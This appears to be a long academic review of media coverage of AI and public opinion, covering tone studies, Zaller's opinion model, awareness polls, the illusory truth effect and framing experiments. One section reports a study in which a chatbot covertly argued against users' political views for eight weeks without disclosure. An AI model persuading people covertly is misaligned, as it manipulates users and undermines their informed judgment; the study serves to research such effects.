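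Many people now hear about AI on social media, where the tone differs from that of the news. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 items about the use of chatbots and similar systems in health from December 2022 to December 2024. The items came from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. TikTok and YouTube were the most positive. News was the least positive, and its average tone was close to neutral. The tone across the five channels generally became more positive over the two years.

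These figures also suggest that newsrooms do more than copy what they receive. The risk of false, biased or otherwise unreliable information came up in 79% of news items but only 57% of research press releases. News items were also more than twice as likely to place a development in its wider social context. However, unlike Sumner and his colleagues, the researchers did not match stories to the releases behind them. News outlets also cover lawsuits and scandals that universities would not announce, so the gap does not show that reporters added warnings to the material they received. News items rarely explained why chatbots make mistakes. Fewer than 3% described how chatbots generate text, compared with 31% of YouTube videos, many of which were lectures or tutorials.

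### Measuring tone by hand and by machine

To measure tone by hand, researchers write rules for what counts as positive or negative, train several people to apply them, and have them code some of the same articles independently. They then calculate how much the coders agree beyond chance. Vicsek and colleagues used a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, and their three coders generally scored above 0.8. Human coders can recognise irony and distinguish a reporter's view from that of a person quoted, but they work slowly, which keeps samples small.

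Coders can agree closely when applying a poor rule, as the chocolate warning shows. Vicsek and colleagues counted a benefit the same way whether an article presented it as possible or certain. We therefore can't tell from their figures for benefits and costs whether journalists overstated either, although they coded grand promises separately.

The simplest automated method counts words. Zhou and colleagues used a program that compares a text with lists of emotional words and scores it from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). This method ignores what the words refer to. The sentence "AI finds deadly cancers that doctors miss" praises AI but contains several negative words, while a TikTok creator who calls a recipe "great" raises the score without making any claim about medicine. Part of the difference between news and TikTok may therefore come from how people write and speak in each.

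Nguyen and Hekman used a more flexible method, in which software gave extra weight to words that were common in one article and rare in the rest, then grouped articles with similar vocabularies. They worked out each frame from the most common words in its group. This works for thousands of articles, but words such as "police", "camera" and "face" show only that a group of articles is about facial recognition, not whether the writers approve of it or want to ban it.

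Zai and colleagues compared hand coding with automated analysis. The software identified topics fairly reliably but often missed which side a speaker took. It also made politicians look too prominent, because it counted every politician an article named, including those who never spoke. It gave too little weight to journalists, who often supply the interpretation without being named.

AI models can now do some of this coding. To find mentions of risk, Zhou and colleagues used a small OpenAI model and checked it against human judgments of 100 items. On average, about 72% of the items it flagged were correct, and it found about 79% of the items it should have flagged. With that many errors, a difference of a few points between channels means little. The 22-point gap between news and press releases is harder to dismiss, unless the model made more mistakes with one than with the other. Even a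 perfect count of human-like descriptions would not show their purpose. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* notes that writers can use such language to repeat a company's story or to attack it, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters".

### Do journalists repeat company claims or exaggerate danger?

Critics accuse journalists of depending on companies for material and of adopting their opinions, and the evidence for the first charge is stronger. Companies supplied many of the topics and quotations in 2018, and they still supplied most of the quotations in the *New York Times* articles from early 2024. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in a product were usually favourable to it. But only a quarter of the articles from 2021–2022 quoted only such people, and some of those were still critical.

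Relying on company sources can also make coverage more frightening, because company heads issue warnings as well as promises. When Axios reported Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, it passed on an industry source's claim and also spread alarm. That story would count as dependent on industry in a study of industry quotations, and as negative in a study of fears. A high share of company sources therefore does not prove that coverage is favourable.

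The charge that journalists exaggerate AI's dangers fits the older coverage poorly. Job losses and threats to humanity were rare topics in the three American newspapers in 2021–2022, when journalists more often complained that AI could do too little. Such fears became more prominent after ChatGPT, but that doesn't show they were exaggerated. Sumner and his colleagues could compare each story with a research paper, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous AI is. The facts also change quickly. A reporter who warned in 2021 that AI agents might attack computer systems on their own could have seemed alarmist, yet Amodei cited such an attack in September 2026.

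Researchers could test part of the charge by comparing warnings in the news with what the speakers said. For example, they could check how many headlines about Amodei's jobs warning dropped the word "could" or the range of one to five years. Applying the same test to his promise to cure cancer would show whether newsrooms treat hopeful and frightening claims differently.

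## What people hear about AI and what they remember

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Pollsters have covered only part of this process for AI, often asking how much people have heard about it but rarely whether they have heard a particular promise or warning.

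### Hearing a message and believing it

In Zaller's model, the chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that she receives it, multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once she has received it:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance given reception)

Suppose a governor promises that AI will speed up the reading of chest scans. If the promise reaches 60% of initially sceptical residents and persuades 15% of those it reaches, 9% of the sceptics will change their minds (0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09). Even if more publicity brought the promise to every sceptic, only 15% would change their minds. A promise twice as convincing would persuade 18% without any extra publicity.

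This calculation treats all sceptics alike, but they differ in how closely they follow the news. Attentive people receive more messages, but they also know more about what a message implies and who is behind it, so they notice sooner when it conflicts with their views. Zaller's "resistance axiom", quoted in *Zaller's RAS Model*, holds that people resist arguments that conflict with their leanings only if they have "the contextual information necessary to perceive a relationship" between the two. A sceptic who knows that the governor has just cut the hospitals' budget may suspect that the software is there to replace radiologists, and so has more reason to object than one who missed that news.

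Suppose the sceptics split evenly into three groups that give the news little, some or a lot of attention. Across the groups, the invented figures below still average 60% reached and 9% moved.

| Attention to news | Hear the promise | Persuaded, of those who hear | Change their minds | Change their minds after a very loud campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 30% | 9% | 27% (90% hear it) |
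| Middling | 70% | 20% | 14% | 19% (95% hear it) |
| High | 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% (all hear it) |

When a message gets ordinary publicity, people who pay moderate attention change their views most, because they hear much more than the inattentive and resist much less than the attentive. When a message is very heavily publicised, nearly everybody hears it, and the least attentive change their views most because they resist it least. They may not stay so easy to persuade. *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory, notes that once a message is familiar as well as heavily publicised, even the least aware should be able to connect it with their basic values.

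Paying attention makes people who already lean towards a message more likely to accept it, because knowing more gives them more reasons to agree. The theory therefore predicts that rival camps will disagree most among their best-informed members. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) found this pattern in a 2008 survey of American voters, on issues from taxes to the war in Iraq, though he admitted that well-informed people might also have reached their views by reasoning from their own values. AI had not yet divided Americans this way in late 2025. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults that October how risky AI would be for society. Between 84% and 87% of Democrats, Republicans and independents called it at least somewhat risky. With so little difference between the parties, even attentive people may not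 have known which messages about AI their side was supposed to resist.

Most messages also compete with opposing ones. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) extended the model to two opposing flows of communication. If the governor's promise wins over 9% of the sceptics and a radiologists' union wins over 9% of an equally large group of supporters, a poll will show no change in overall support, even though 9% of residents have switched sides.

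Even if someone accepts a message, it may not affect what they tell a pollster. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that people answer survey questions by recalling a few of their ideas on the subject, especially ones that recent events or the questionnaire have brought up. This is the "sample" step in the Receive-Accept-Sample theory. A resident who believes that AI will speed up diagnoses but cost her brother his job could sound favourable in a survey about hospitals and hostile in one about employment, without having changed her mind.

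Twenty years after the book, Zaller still thought the core of the model was sound, but he had come to believe that the book neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. He also noted that politicians often choose their messages to suit what they think the public already wants. AI companies may likewise promise medical cures partly because the public already welcomes AI in medicine. If so, finding that people like the idea of AI cures does not show that the promise persuaded them.

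### How much people say they have heard

For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 panel study, the research company SSRS surveyed about 1,300 US adults in February–March and about as many in June–July, all from a panel recruited by random sampling. Of the first group, 1,241 people (93%) also took part the second time, so dropouts can't have distorted the comparison much.

In both waves, participants said how much they had "heard, read, or seen" about AI. In the summer, 23% answered "a great deal", 20% "a lot", 34% "a moderate amount", 19% "a little" and 5% "nothing at all". The top two answers total 43%, about the same as the 45% in the spring. Narrative Strategies (2026), which used different answer options, found that 48% of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI.

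People who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month reported hearing much more about it than others did. Of these users, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of people who had not used AI in that time. News stories may have led some people to try a chatbot, and using one may make people more interested in news about AI. Daily users may also count their own chats as something they have "seen" about AI, in which case the question partly measures how much they use it.

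Young adults had heard the most about AI, with 57% of those under 30 answering "a great deal" or "a lot", compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults are also among the most negative about AI, so ignorance can't be the main reason for their views. The reason might be what they have heard, but the question measured only how much, not whether it was a promise of cures, a warning about jobs or a friend's complaint about homework.

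The answers are also unstable. Annenberg asked the same people in spring and summer how much they had heard about AI, and the correlation between their two answers was 0.56. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the spring answers were no guide to the summer ones. Some people had heard more by July, but others probably chose a different word for the same vague impression.

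Such errors can make the news look less influential than it is. The political scientist Larry Bartels argued in *Messages received* that media effects are more common than earlier analyses had found. If nobody's exposure had really changed between the two waves, a correlation of 0.56 would mean that almost half the variation in the answers was noise. Simply comparing people who had heard more with those who had heard less would then show only a little over half of the true effect.

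This affects how to interpret the Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding that using AI predicted a less negative outlook and hearing about it did not. The difference may partly reflect how accurately each was measured. People reported their use of AI more consistently (with a correlation of 0.66) than how much they had heard about it, and an analysis of two related causes tends to overstate the effect of the one measured more accurately. Hopeful and frightening messages could also have cancelled each other out, since the question combines them. The finding shows that the amount people say they have heard about AI is a poor guide to their attitudes, but it leaves open how much particular messages matter.

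### What comes to mind without help

Researchers test memory in two ways. In a recall test, people have to name a message without help. In a recognition test, they see or hear the message and say whether they have come across it before. Recognition is easier, just as it is easier to pick a colleague's name from a list than to remember it unprompted.

The best study of what people associate with AI predates ChatGPT. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 US adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Two coders independently sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

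| What the answer contained | Share | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| General remarks about technology | 48% | Robots, computers |
| AI as danger | 13% | Machines taking over, surveillance, job losses |
| Science fiction | 11% | *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* |
| Particular products or uses | 9% | Alexa, Siri, self-driving cars |
| AI as progress | 9% | Being helpful, a better future |

At most 22% used either of the frames that dominate the public debate. Robots came up in 554 answers and job losses in 38. The researchers asked only for a first thought, so the others may still have remembered news about AI. The associations have probably changed since then, as chatbots came to mind far more often than robots in the 2026 survey by Gottfried and her colleagues.

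People mentioned danger more often than progress in their answers, whereas 55% of the news coverage that Brewer and his colleagues examined used the progress frame and 33% used the danger frame. People may remember threats better than benefits, or they may have picked up their fears from films. However, the comparison is less reliable than it seems, because the coverage ran from March to October 2020 and most of it appeared after people had answered.

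People who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention both danger and progress, as we would expect if they got both ideas from the news. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the participants again that autumn. Among people with the same attitude in March, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable, on a five-point scale of support for AI, than those who rarely followed it. The effect is modest and consistent with coverage that leaned hopeful. But participants chose how much news to follow, and technology enthusiasts might have become more favourable without it. More than a third of the original participants also did not return for the second survey.

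In a more recent poll, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 US adults spoke their answers into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April. Respondents were asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies, most of which were listed with their products, such as "OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT)". Most people had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart, so recognising ChatGPT evidently doesn't give people an opinion of OpenAI.

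People often remembered a particular event. In the answers that accompany Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), a woman from Ohio said she had warmed to Anthropic when she heard that it had refused to give in to the White House. Several people answering a question about military targeting in Iran brought up the bombing of a girls' school, which the question had not mentioned. A few also said that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. That is close to what the industry itself has warned, but Slingshot does not report anyone repeating a forecast with its number and date.

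### Testing memory with invented items

People may say they have heard of something when they haven't, either because they want to seem informed or because they mistake it for something similar. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask about something that does not exist. In an American study from 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered an opinion on it.

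In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey gave 2,187 registered voters a list of ten real technology companies and an invented one, Moros, and asked which they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). Only 1.8% ticked Moros, so false recognition is rare, at least for company names on a tick list.

Their results look strange compared with those of a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research, which asked 4,655 people for their opinion of several companies and let them answer that they hadn't heard enough to say. The campaign group Climate Power published the survey's results in *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026).

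| Company | Had heard of it (March 2026) | Gave an opinion of it (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | 97% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 65% |
| Anthropic | 47% | 21% |
| xAI | 15% | 44% |
| Moros (invented) | 1.8% | Not asked |

The order makes sense for Anthropic, since many people know a company's name without having a view of it. Its dispute with the Department of Defense was also in the headlines by March, which may have widened the gap. But nearly three times as many people had an opinion of xAI as said they had heard of it. People can easily skip a name on a tick list, but they are more likely to answer when asked about one company at a time. The name also gives strong hints, because it contains "AI" and resembles X, Elon Musk's social network, which was on the same list. Negative opinions of xAI outnumbered positive ones three to one, and Slingshot Strategies found that people judged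 its chatbot, Grok, largely by how they already felt about Musk. Some of the 44% were probably judging Musk or AI in general.

People are likely to claim to recognise invented promises more often than invented names. "Moros" resembles nothing in the news, but an invented promise that AI will cure diabetes by 2032 would sound familiar to anyone who had heard that AI would cure cancer. No published poll appears to have tested invented AI promises, but suppose 15% of respondents claimed to recognise one and 40% claimed to recognise a real promise. If 15% of those who didn't remember the real promise also claimed to recognise it, the share who actually remembered it would be (40 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15), or about 29%.

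### Promises and warnings that pollsters seldom test

Few polls ask whether people have heard a specific claim about AI. Pollsters usually state the claim and then ask for a reaction. For example, YouGov described the 2023 pause letter to people and asked whether they supported the idea, so the answers can't show how many had already heard of the letter.

Slingshot did much the same with Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, which had first appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It told people the forecast, attributing it to an unnamed "AI executive", and asked how it made them feel about AI. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. The poll guaranteed what Zaller calls reception, so it measured only how people reacted once they had heard the forecast. If half the country had never heard it, the 48% figure would greatly overstate the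 alarm the forecast had caused.

Agreement with a warning doesn't show that people heard it either. Verasight's *Americans widely expect AI to disrupt entry-level office jobs* (2025) found that in December 2025, 76% of adults expected AI to disrupt these jobs at least a moderate amount within five years. Some may have been repeating Amodei. Others may have seen their employer stop hiring graduates, or found the idea plausible when the question suggested it.

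Slingshot told interviewees that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children, then asked how they felt about it. In reply, 13% said they hadn't heard about it. The true share was probably higher, because many people learning of the scandal from the question would simply have expressed their disgust.

The survey by Eom and colleagues, a rare exception to the usual practice, asked people whether they had heard others say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up. Forty-seven percent agreed, 30% disagreed and 23% neither agreed nor disagreed. That last answer is odd when people are asked about their own memory, which suggests that the agree/disagree format did not suit the question. About 40% said they knew what people mean by "hallucinate", while 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even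 when it sounds definitive.

Few people seem to know how chatbots work. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how systems such as ChatGPT work, before an experiment on political messages. People could choose prediction, a fixed set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain, and they earned a reward for a correct answer. Only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so many people seem to have had a mistaken idea of the technology rather than no idea. The health news that Zhou and her colleagues examined would have done little to correct it, because it rarely explained how chatbots work.

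People can thus accept a warning's advice without knowing the reason for it or remembering anyone giving it. Some may have read about AI's mistakes and forgotten where. Others needed no warning because they had seen the mistakes themselves. Of the people Eom and her colleagues questioned, 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, and fewer remembered hearing that it could.

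## Whether repeating a promise makes people believe it

Dario Amodei has said at least four times since October 2024 that AI will bring cures for major diseases, and news outlets have repeated the claim many more times. Repetition adds no evidence, but psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect with trivia, and it is less clear how well it applies to a disputed promise from a company that sells AI.

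### The first experiment

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few students were likely to know the answers. They included the true statement that lithium is the lightest metal and the false one that the capybara, a South American rodent, is the largest marsupial. The students rated two more lists of 60 at two-week intervals. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other 40 were new each time.

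On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 in the first session to 4.6 in the second and 4.7 in the third. Ratings of the new statements did not change. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements as well as true ones, so the students can't simply have looked up the answers between sessions, which would have lowered their ratings of the false statements.

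The half-point gain is modest, and the ratings stayed fairly close to the middle of the scale. Repetition made unsure students lean a little further towards "true", but the experiment doesn't show that repetition can turn disbelief into belief.

### Why familiar statements seem true

The leading explanation is processing fluency, the psychologists' term for how easily people take in a statement. Someone who reads for the first time the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial has to recall what a capybara is and connect it with marsupials. When she reads the claim again two weeks later, she does this more easily, even if she has forgotten the first reading. She notices the ease but not its source, and takes it as a sign that the claim is true. This habit is often sensible, because statements that come easily to us in everyday life are frequently true. It misleads her when the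 ease comes only from having read the claim before.

Some of the evidence for this account doesn't involve repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that people also give higher truth ratings to statements in an easily readable typeface or in clear speech. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, report that researchers have even reversed the effect by getting participants to associate ease with falsehood. So people seem to have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth, and can learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood instead.

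Repetition may also strengthen the links in memory between the ideas in a statement. Someone may not connect "AI" and "cancer" until a dozen news stories have mentioned them together. After that, each brings the other to mind and the promise sounds coherent. This would help explain why a paraphrase seems to work as well as an exact repetition. Ye and colleagues found only 16 results for paraphrases, but the average effect was no smaller than for repeated wording. That matters for AI because speakers seldom repeat a promise word for word. Altman spoke of curing diseases "at an unprecedented rate" and Amodei of "relics of the past", but many listeners will remember both as "AI will cure diseases".

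### How much repetition adds

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of 51 studies and measured the effect of repetition in two ways. People rated repeated statements as truer than new statements on the same list, by about half a standard deviation. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread.) Their ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second time they encountered it. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to promises, since people who hear a promise again don't usually rate it beside a batch of unfamiliar ones.

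In February 2026, Ye and colleagues reviewed 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect, which suggests that some researchers who found nothing did not publish. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference.

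The effect varied a great deal with the kind of statement and with what people did when they first met it.

| Kind of statement or first meeting | Effect, in standard deviations | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| People only read or heard the statement | 0.47 | 73 |
| People judged whether it was true | 0.10 | 78 |
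| The researchers signalled that it was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| The researchers signalled that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| People rated it again more than a week later | 0.25 | 41 |

These comparisons are rough, because studies that used headlines, for example, also differed from the others in other ways. Marketing claims are the most similar to AI promises, but 12 results are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Many people encounter AI promises in headlines, which produced one of the smallest effects. However, many of the headlines came from research on misinformation, and some were probably easy to recognise as false.

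When people judged a statement's truth the first time they encountered it, repetition had almost no effect, but this protection seems to wear off after about two days. That may be why Hasher and colleagues, who waited two weeks between sessions, found an effect even though their students judged every statement. A reader who asks herself whether AI will really cure cancer may therefore be no less susceptible to hearing the claim repeated a week later.

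All these figures are for statements that people had seen only once before the test, because Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement several times. To test what further repetitions add, Hassan and Barber showed people true but obscure facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times in a session that lasted over an hour. A week later, 57 people rated these facts and some new ones on a scale from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). New facts scored 3.64 on average. Facts that people had seen once scored 4.26, those they had seen nine times 4.78, and those they had seen 27 times 4.87. The first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight about 0.07 each, and the last 18 about 0.005 each.

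Hassan and Barber describe this curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of times people encounter a statement adds about the same amount. Their averages flatten even faster. If we count the final test as an encounter, going from one to two added 0.62 points, while going from 10 to 19, almost a doubling, added nothing. The exact shape is uncertain with so few participants, but a similar experiment with up to nine showings also found that the first showing mattered most. A company would therefore gain more by reaching people who have never heard its promise than by repeating it to people who have already heard it ten times.

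Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, which makes small loans to poor people. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared in the interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers trust the founder less and think he was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief again. Similarly, in a meta-analysis of advertising research by Schmidt and Eisend, attitudes improved over roughly the first ten exposures and then declined.

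People may be less suspicious of repeated AI promises, because they hear them from different speakers over months rather than seven times in one interview. Hassan and Barber also mention preliminary results from their laboratory suggesting that repetitions work better when spread out.

### What people already know

In 2015 Lisa Fazio and her colleagues showed that repetition can make a statement such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" seem truer even to people who could have named the cheetah. The researchers concluded that people often judge a statement by how easy it is to process and don't consult what they know. Later experiments with 324 participants suggested instead that people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only when they find none. Nobody has yet explained the discrepancy. If ease comes first, a familiar promise could persuade even a cancer specialist who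 isn't thinking hard, but if knowledge comes first, repetition will mainly affect people who know little about the subject.

Repetition can also make a statement seem more plausible to people who still reject it. Fazio and other colleagues found that repetition raised the ratings even of claims like "The Earth is a perfect square", though other researchers did not find a reliable effect for extremely implausible statements. Someone whose rating of the square-Earth claim rises from 1.2 to 1.4 on a six-point scale still thinks it is false. Similarly, a sceptic might find the promise of a cancer cure slightly less absurd after hearing it ten times and still reject it.

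### Tests outside the laboratory

Evidence from daily life is older than the experiments. During the Second World War, Allport and Lepkin surveyed people about rumours and found that they were more likely to believe those they had heard before. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* treats this result as a forerunner of the later research. But people may forget rumours they find ridiculous, and friends who spread a rumour may also give reasons for it. In 2022 Fazio and her colleagues avoided these problems by sending trivia statements to people's phones over about two weeks and choosing at random which to repeat. The repeated statements seemed truer, which shows that the effect survives the interruptions of an ordinary day, and the earliest repetitions again added most. The statements were trivia, though, and people had agreed to read them.

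People who scroll past a promise while doing something else may be less affected by its repetition. *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* reports three experiments on people who had to divide their attention. Hassan and Barber, however, suspect that their long sessions strengthened the effect by boring participants, because people who read without thinking critically are more susceptible. Both could be right, since a reader has to take in a statement for it to become familiar, but the more she thinks about whether it is true, the less its familiarity influences her judgment.

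Hassan and Barber also cite a study of two American television hosts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity played it down until mid-March. Greater viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with about a third more cases and deaths. Hassan and Barber attribute this to the repeated messages, but the comparison can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of content. Viewers of the two programmes heard different claims, and a single warning from a trusted host might have been enough to keep someone at home.

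### Promises people can and cannot check

Few participants in these experiments had any reason to care whether the zipper was invented in Norway. Ye and colleagues note that the effect persists even when researchers offer people incentives for accuracy, but a small bonus gives people less reason to think carefully than a tumour or an unpaid bill does.

The promise that AI will cure cancer is like the statements in the experiments in that it is plausible, most people can't judge it, and no event in their own lives will contradict it for years. A patient could learn that a particular drug has failed, but not that AI will never cure her disease. Familiarity can therefore influence belief in this promise more than belief in a claim that people can test. Even so, a gain like the one in the experiments would leave many listeners unsure. People in Hassan and Barber's study rated new facts slightly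 above the middle of the scale, so repetition strengthened a weak inclination to believe them. Nobody knows whether it would do as much for a promise that people are initially inclined to reject.

The promise that "AI will lower your bills" is different because households get a bill every month. The bill doesn't show what they would have paid without AI, so it can't strictly prove or disprove the promise. But most people whose electricity costs rise will probably think the promise is false, and each new bill will remind them of the higher cost. The leopard experiment doesn't show that repetition would overcome this, because people who overlook a fact about cheetahs they learned at school may still remember what they paid last month.

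Promises about AI also meet opposition, which trivia seldom does. When researchers signalled that a statement was false the first time people encountered it, repetition made people rate it as less true than a new statement. The kind of signal mattered, although the evidence for each kind is thin. Telling people later that a statement was false, or that its source was unreliable, reversed the usual effect of repetition, while simple labels had no reliable influence. Karl Lauterbach's comment that Amodei's ten-year timetable is impossible could therefore weaken belief in the promise more than a line saying that some experts disagree. But readers have to remember the objection along with the promise, and nobody can yet establish that AI will not cure cancer by 2036.

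Opponents can repeat themselves as well. Someone who often reads that AI will cure cancer and just as often that the promise is hype will find both statements easy to process, and ease alone can't tell her which to believe. The meta-analysis can't settle what happens then, because Ye and colleagues excluded experiments in which a later statement contradicted the earlier one. They also excluded studies that measured agreement instead of perceived truth, and people can believe a promise about AI without supporting its development. (Which promises people actually believe is a separate question, and surveys answer it better than laboratory experiments.)

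### Years of exposure to the same picture

Cultivation theory makes a broader claim than the illusory truth effect. It holds that years of media exposure shift people's picture of the world towards the one the media present, even if no single statement is repeated. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s to explain the effects of television. Crime is much more common in television drama than in most neighbourhoods, and Gerbner argued that heavy viewers therefore overestimated their chance of becoming victims.

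Researchers call a shift in such estimates first-order cultivation. Second-order cultivation is a change in general outlook, such as coming to feel that most people can't be trusted. With AI, first-order cultivation could lead a viewer to expect machines to match human abilities within five years, while second-order cultivation could create a general sense of dread or hope about the future. Films and news stories could have either effect without repeating a specific claim.

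*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, *New Media & Society*, March 2026) applied this distinction to AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. It examined how exposure to AI in news and in entertainment was associated with people's estimates of AI's development and their outlook on it. The subtitle describes "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways", meaning that news and entertainment were related differently to people's estimates and feelings. Counting total hours of media exposure would therefore hide a difference between someone who reads about AI in a newspaper and someone who watches *The Terminator*.

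Media use and outlook could be associated without any cultivation. Somebody who already expects human-level AI within a few years has good reason to follow news about it. A programmer may both read more about AI and expect more from it because of her work. People who follow the news may also give earlier dates for human-level AI because they are better informed. Gerbner could compare viewers' fears with crime statistics to see who was mistaken, but no comparable figures exist for a technology whose arrival date is unknown.

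A panel study by Brewer and colleagues linked technology news to growing support for AI, and it is better evidence for cultivation than a single survey would be. Studies of science fiction have produced conflicting results. Young and Carpenter found in 2018 that viewers had more reservations about developments in robotics, while other researchers have found that viewers were more supportive of AI.

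Films may also make a future easy to picture without making it seem likely. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) tried to separate these effects by distinguishing the futures people could imagine from those they considered probable. This matters for polls that ask what first comes to mind about AI, because a person who answers "killer robots" may be naming her most vivid image rather than what she expects.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

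Few experiments have randomly assigned people to slow, repeated persuasion in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

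Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was about 11 to 21 times as effective, depending on the measure. The researchers registered their design in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result afterwards.

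The experiment counts against the idea that messages build up unnoticed until they transform people's opinions. It also suggests that people don't always resist persuasion when it is open, although readers of the microcredit interview did. A conversation can address a person's particular objections, unlike a newspaper article that states the same claim seven times.

But the covert chatbot argued only when users brought up the subject, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If only one in ten did, an average effect of 1 point across the whole group would mean an effect of 10 points among those who heard the arguments. So this way of delivering a message had little effect overall, but each repetition may still have been effective. The 21 points may also overstate the lasting effect of an open conversation, since the effects of single messages often fade.

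The chatbot also had a harder task than making a statement sound familiar, because it argued against views that people already held. Many people who hear that AI will cure cancer have no firm view to defend. The chatbot could also vary its arguments, whereas the illusory truth effect depends on repeating the same idea. Velez and colleagues measured support for a policy, not whether people thought a claim was true. To test a promise about AI in the same way, researchers would have to randomly vary how often people encountered it over several weeks, count how often they noticed it, and then ask separately whether they believed it and whether they supported AI.

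## What happens when people are shown a hopeful or a fearful account

A single text about AI can change what people say about the technology within minutes. Most survey experiments on this compare people shown a hopeful account, a fearful account or neither. The effects range from almost nothing to about a seventh of the answer scale, and would probably be smaller if the same texts appeared in a newspaper.

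### A sentence or a whole article

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) told some people in one sentence that AI could make everyone safer and solve many of the world's problems, and told others that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the fearful one. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed how people responded to the sentences.

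These small effects are not surprising, because both sentences began with "Some say", which presents the claim as someone else's opinion, and neither gave a reason to believe it.

In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen ran an experiment with 3,165 US adults, published in *Science Communication* as *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2025). One group read a 426-word mock news article headed "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, facial recognition that makes the public safer and lessons tailored to each pupil. Another group read a pessimistic 405-word text on the same subjects, which warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

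On a seven-point scale, support for further development of AI was 0.24 points higher after the hopeful article than in the control group, and 0.67 points lower after the fearful one. The paper gives the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Beliefs about AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life were 0.40 points more positive after the hopeful article and 0.80 points more negative after the fearful one.

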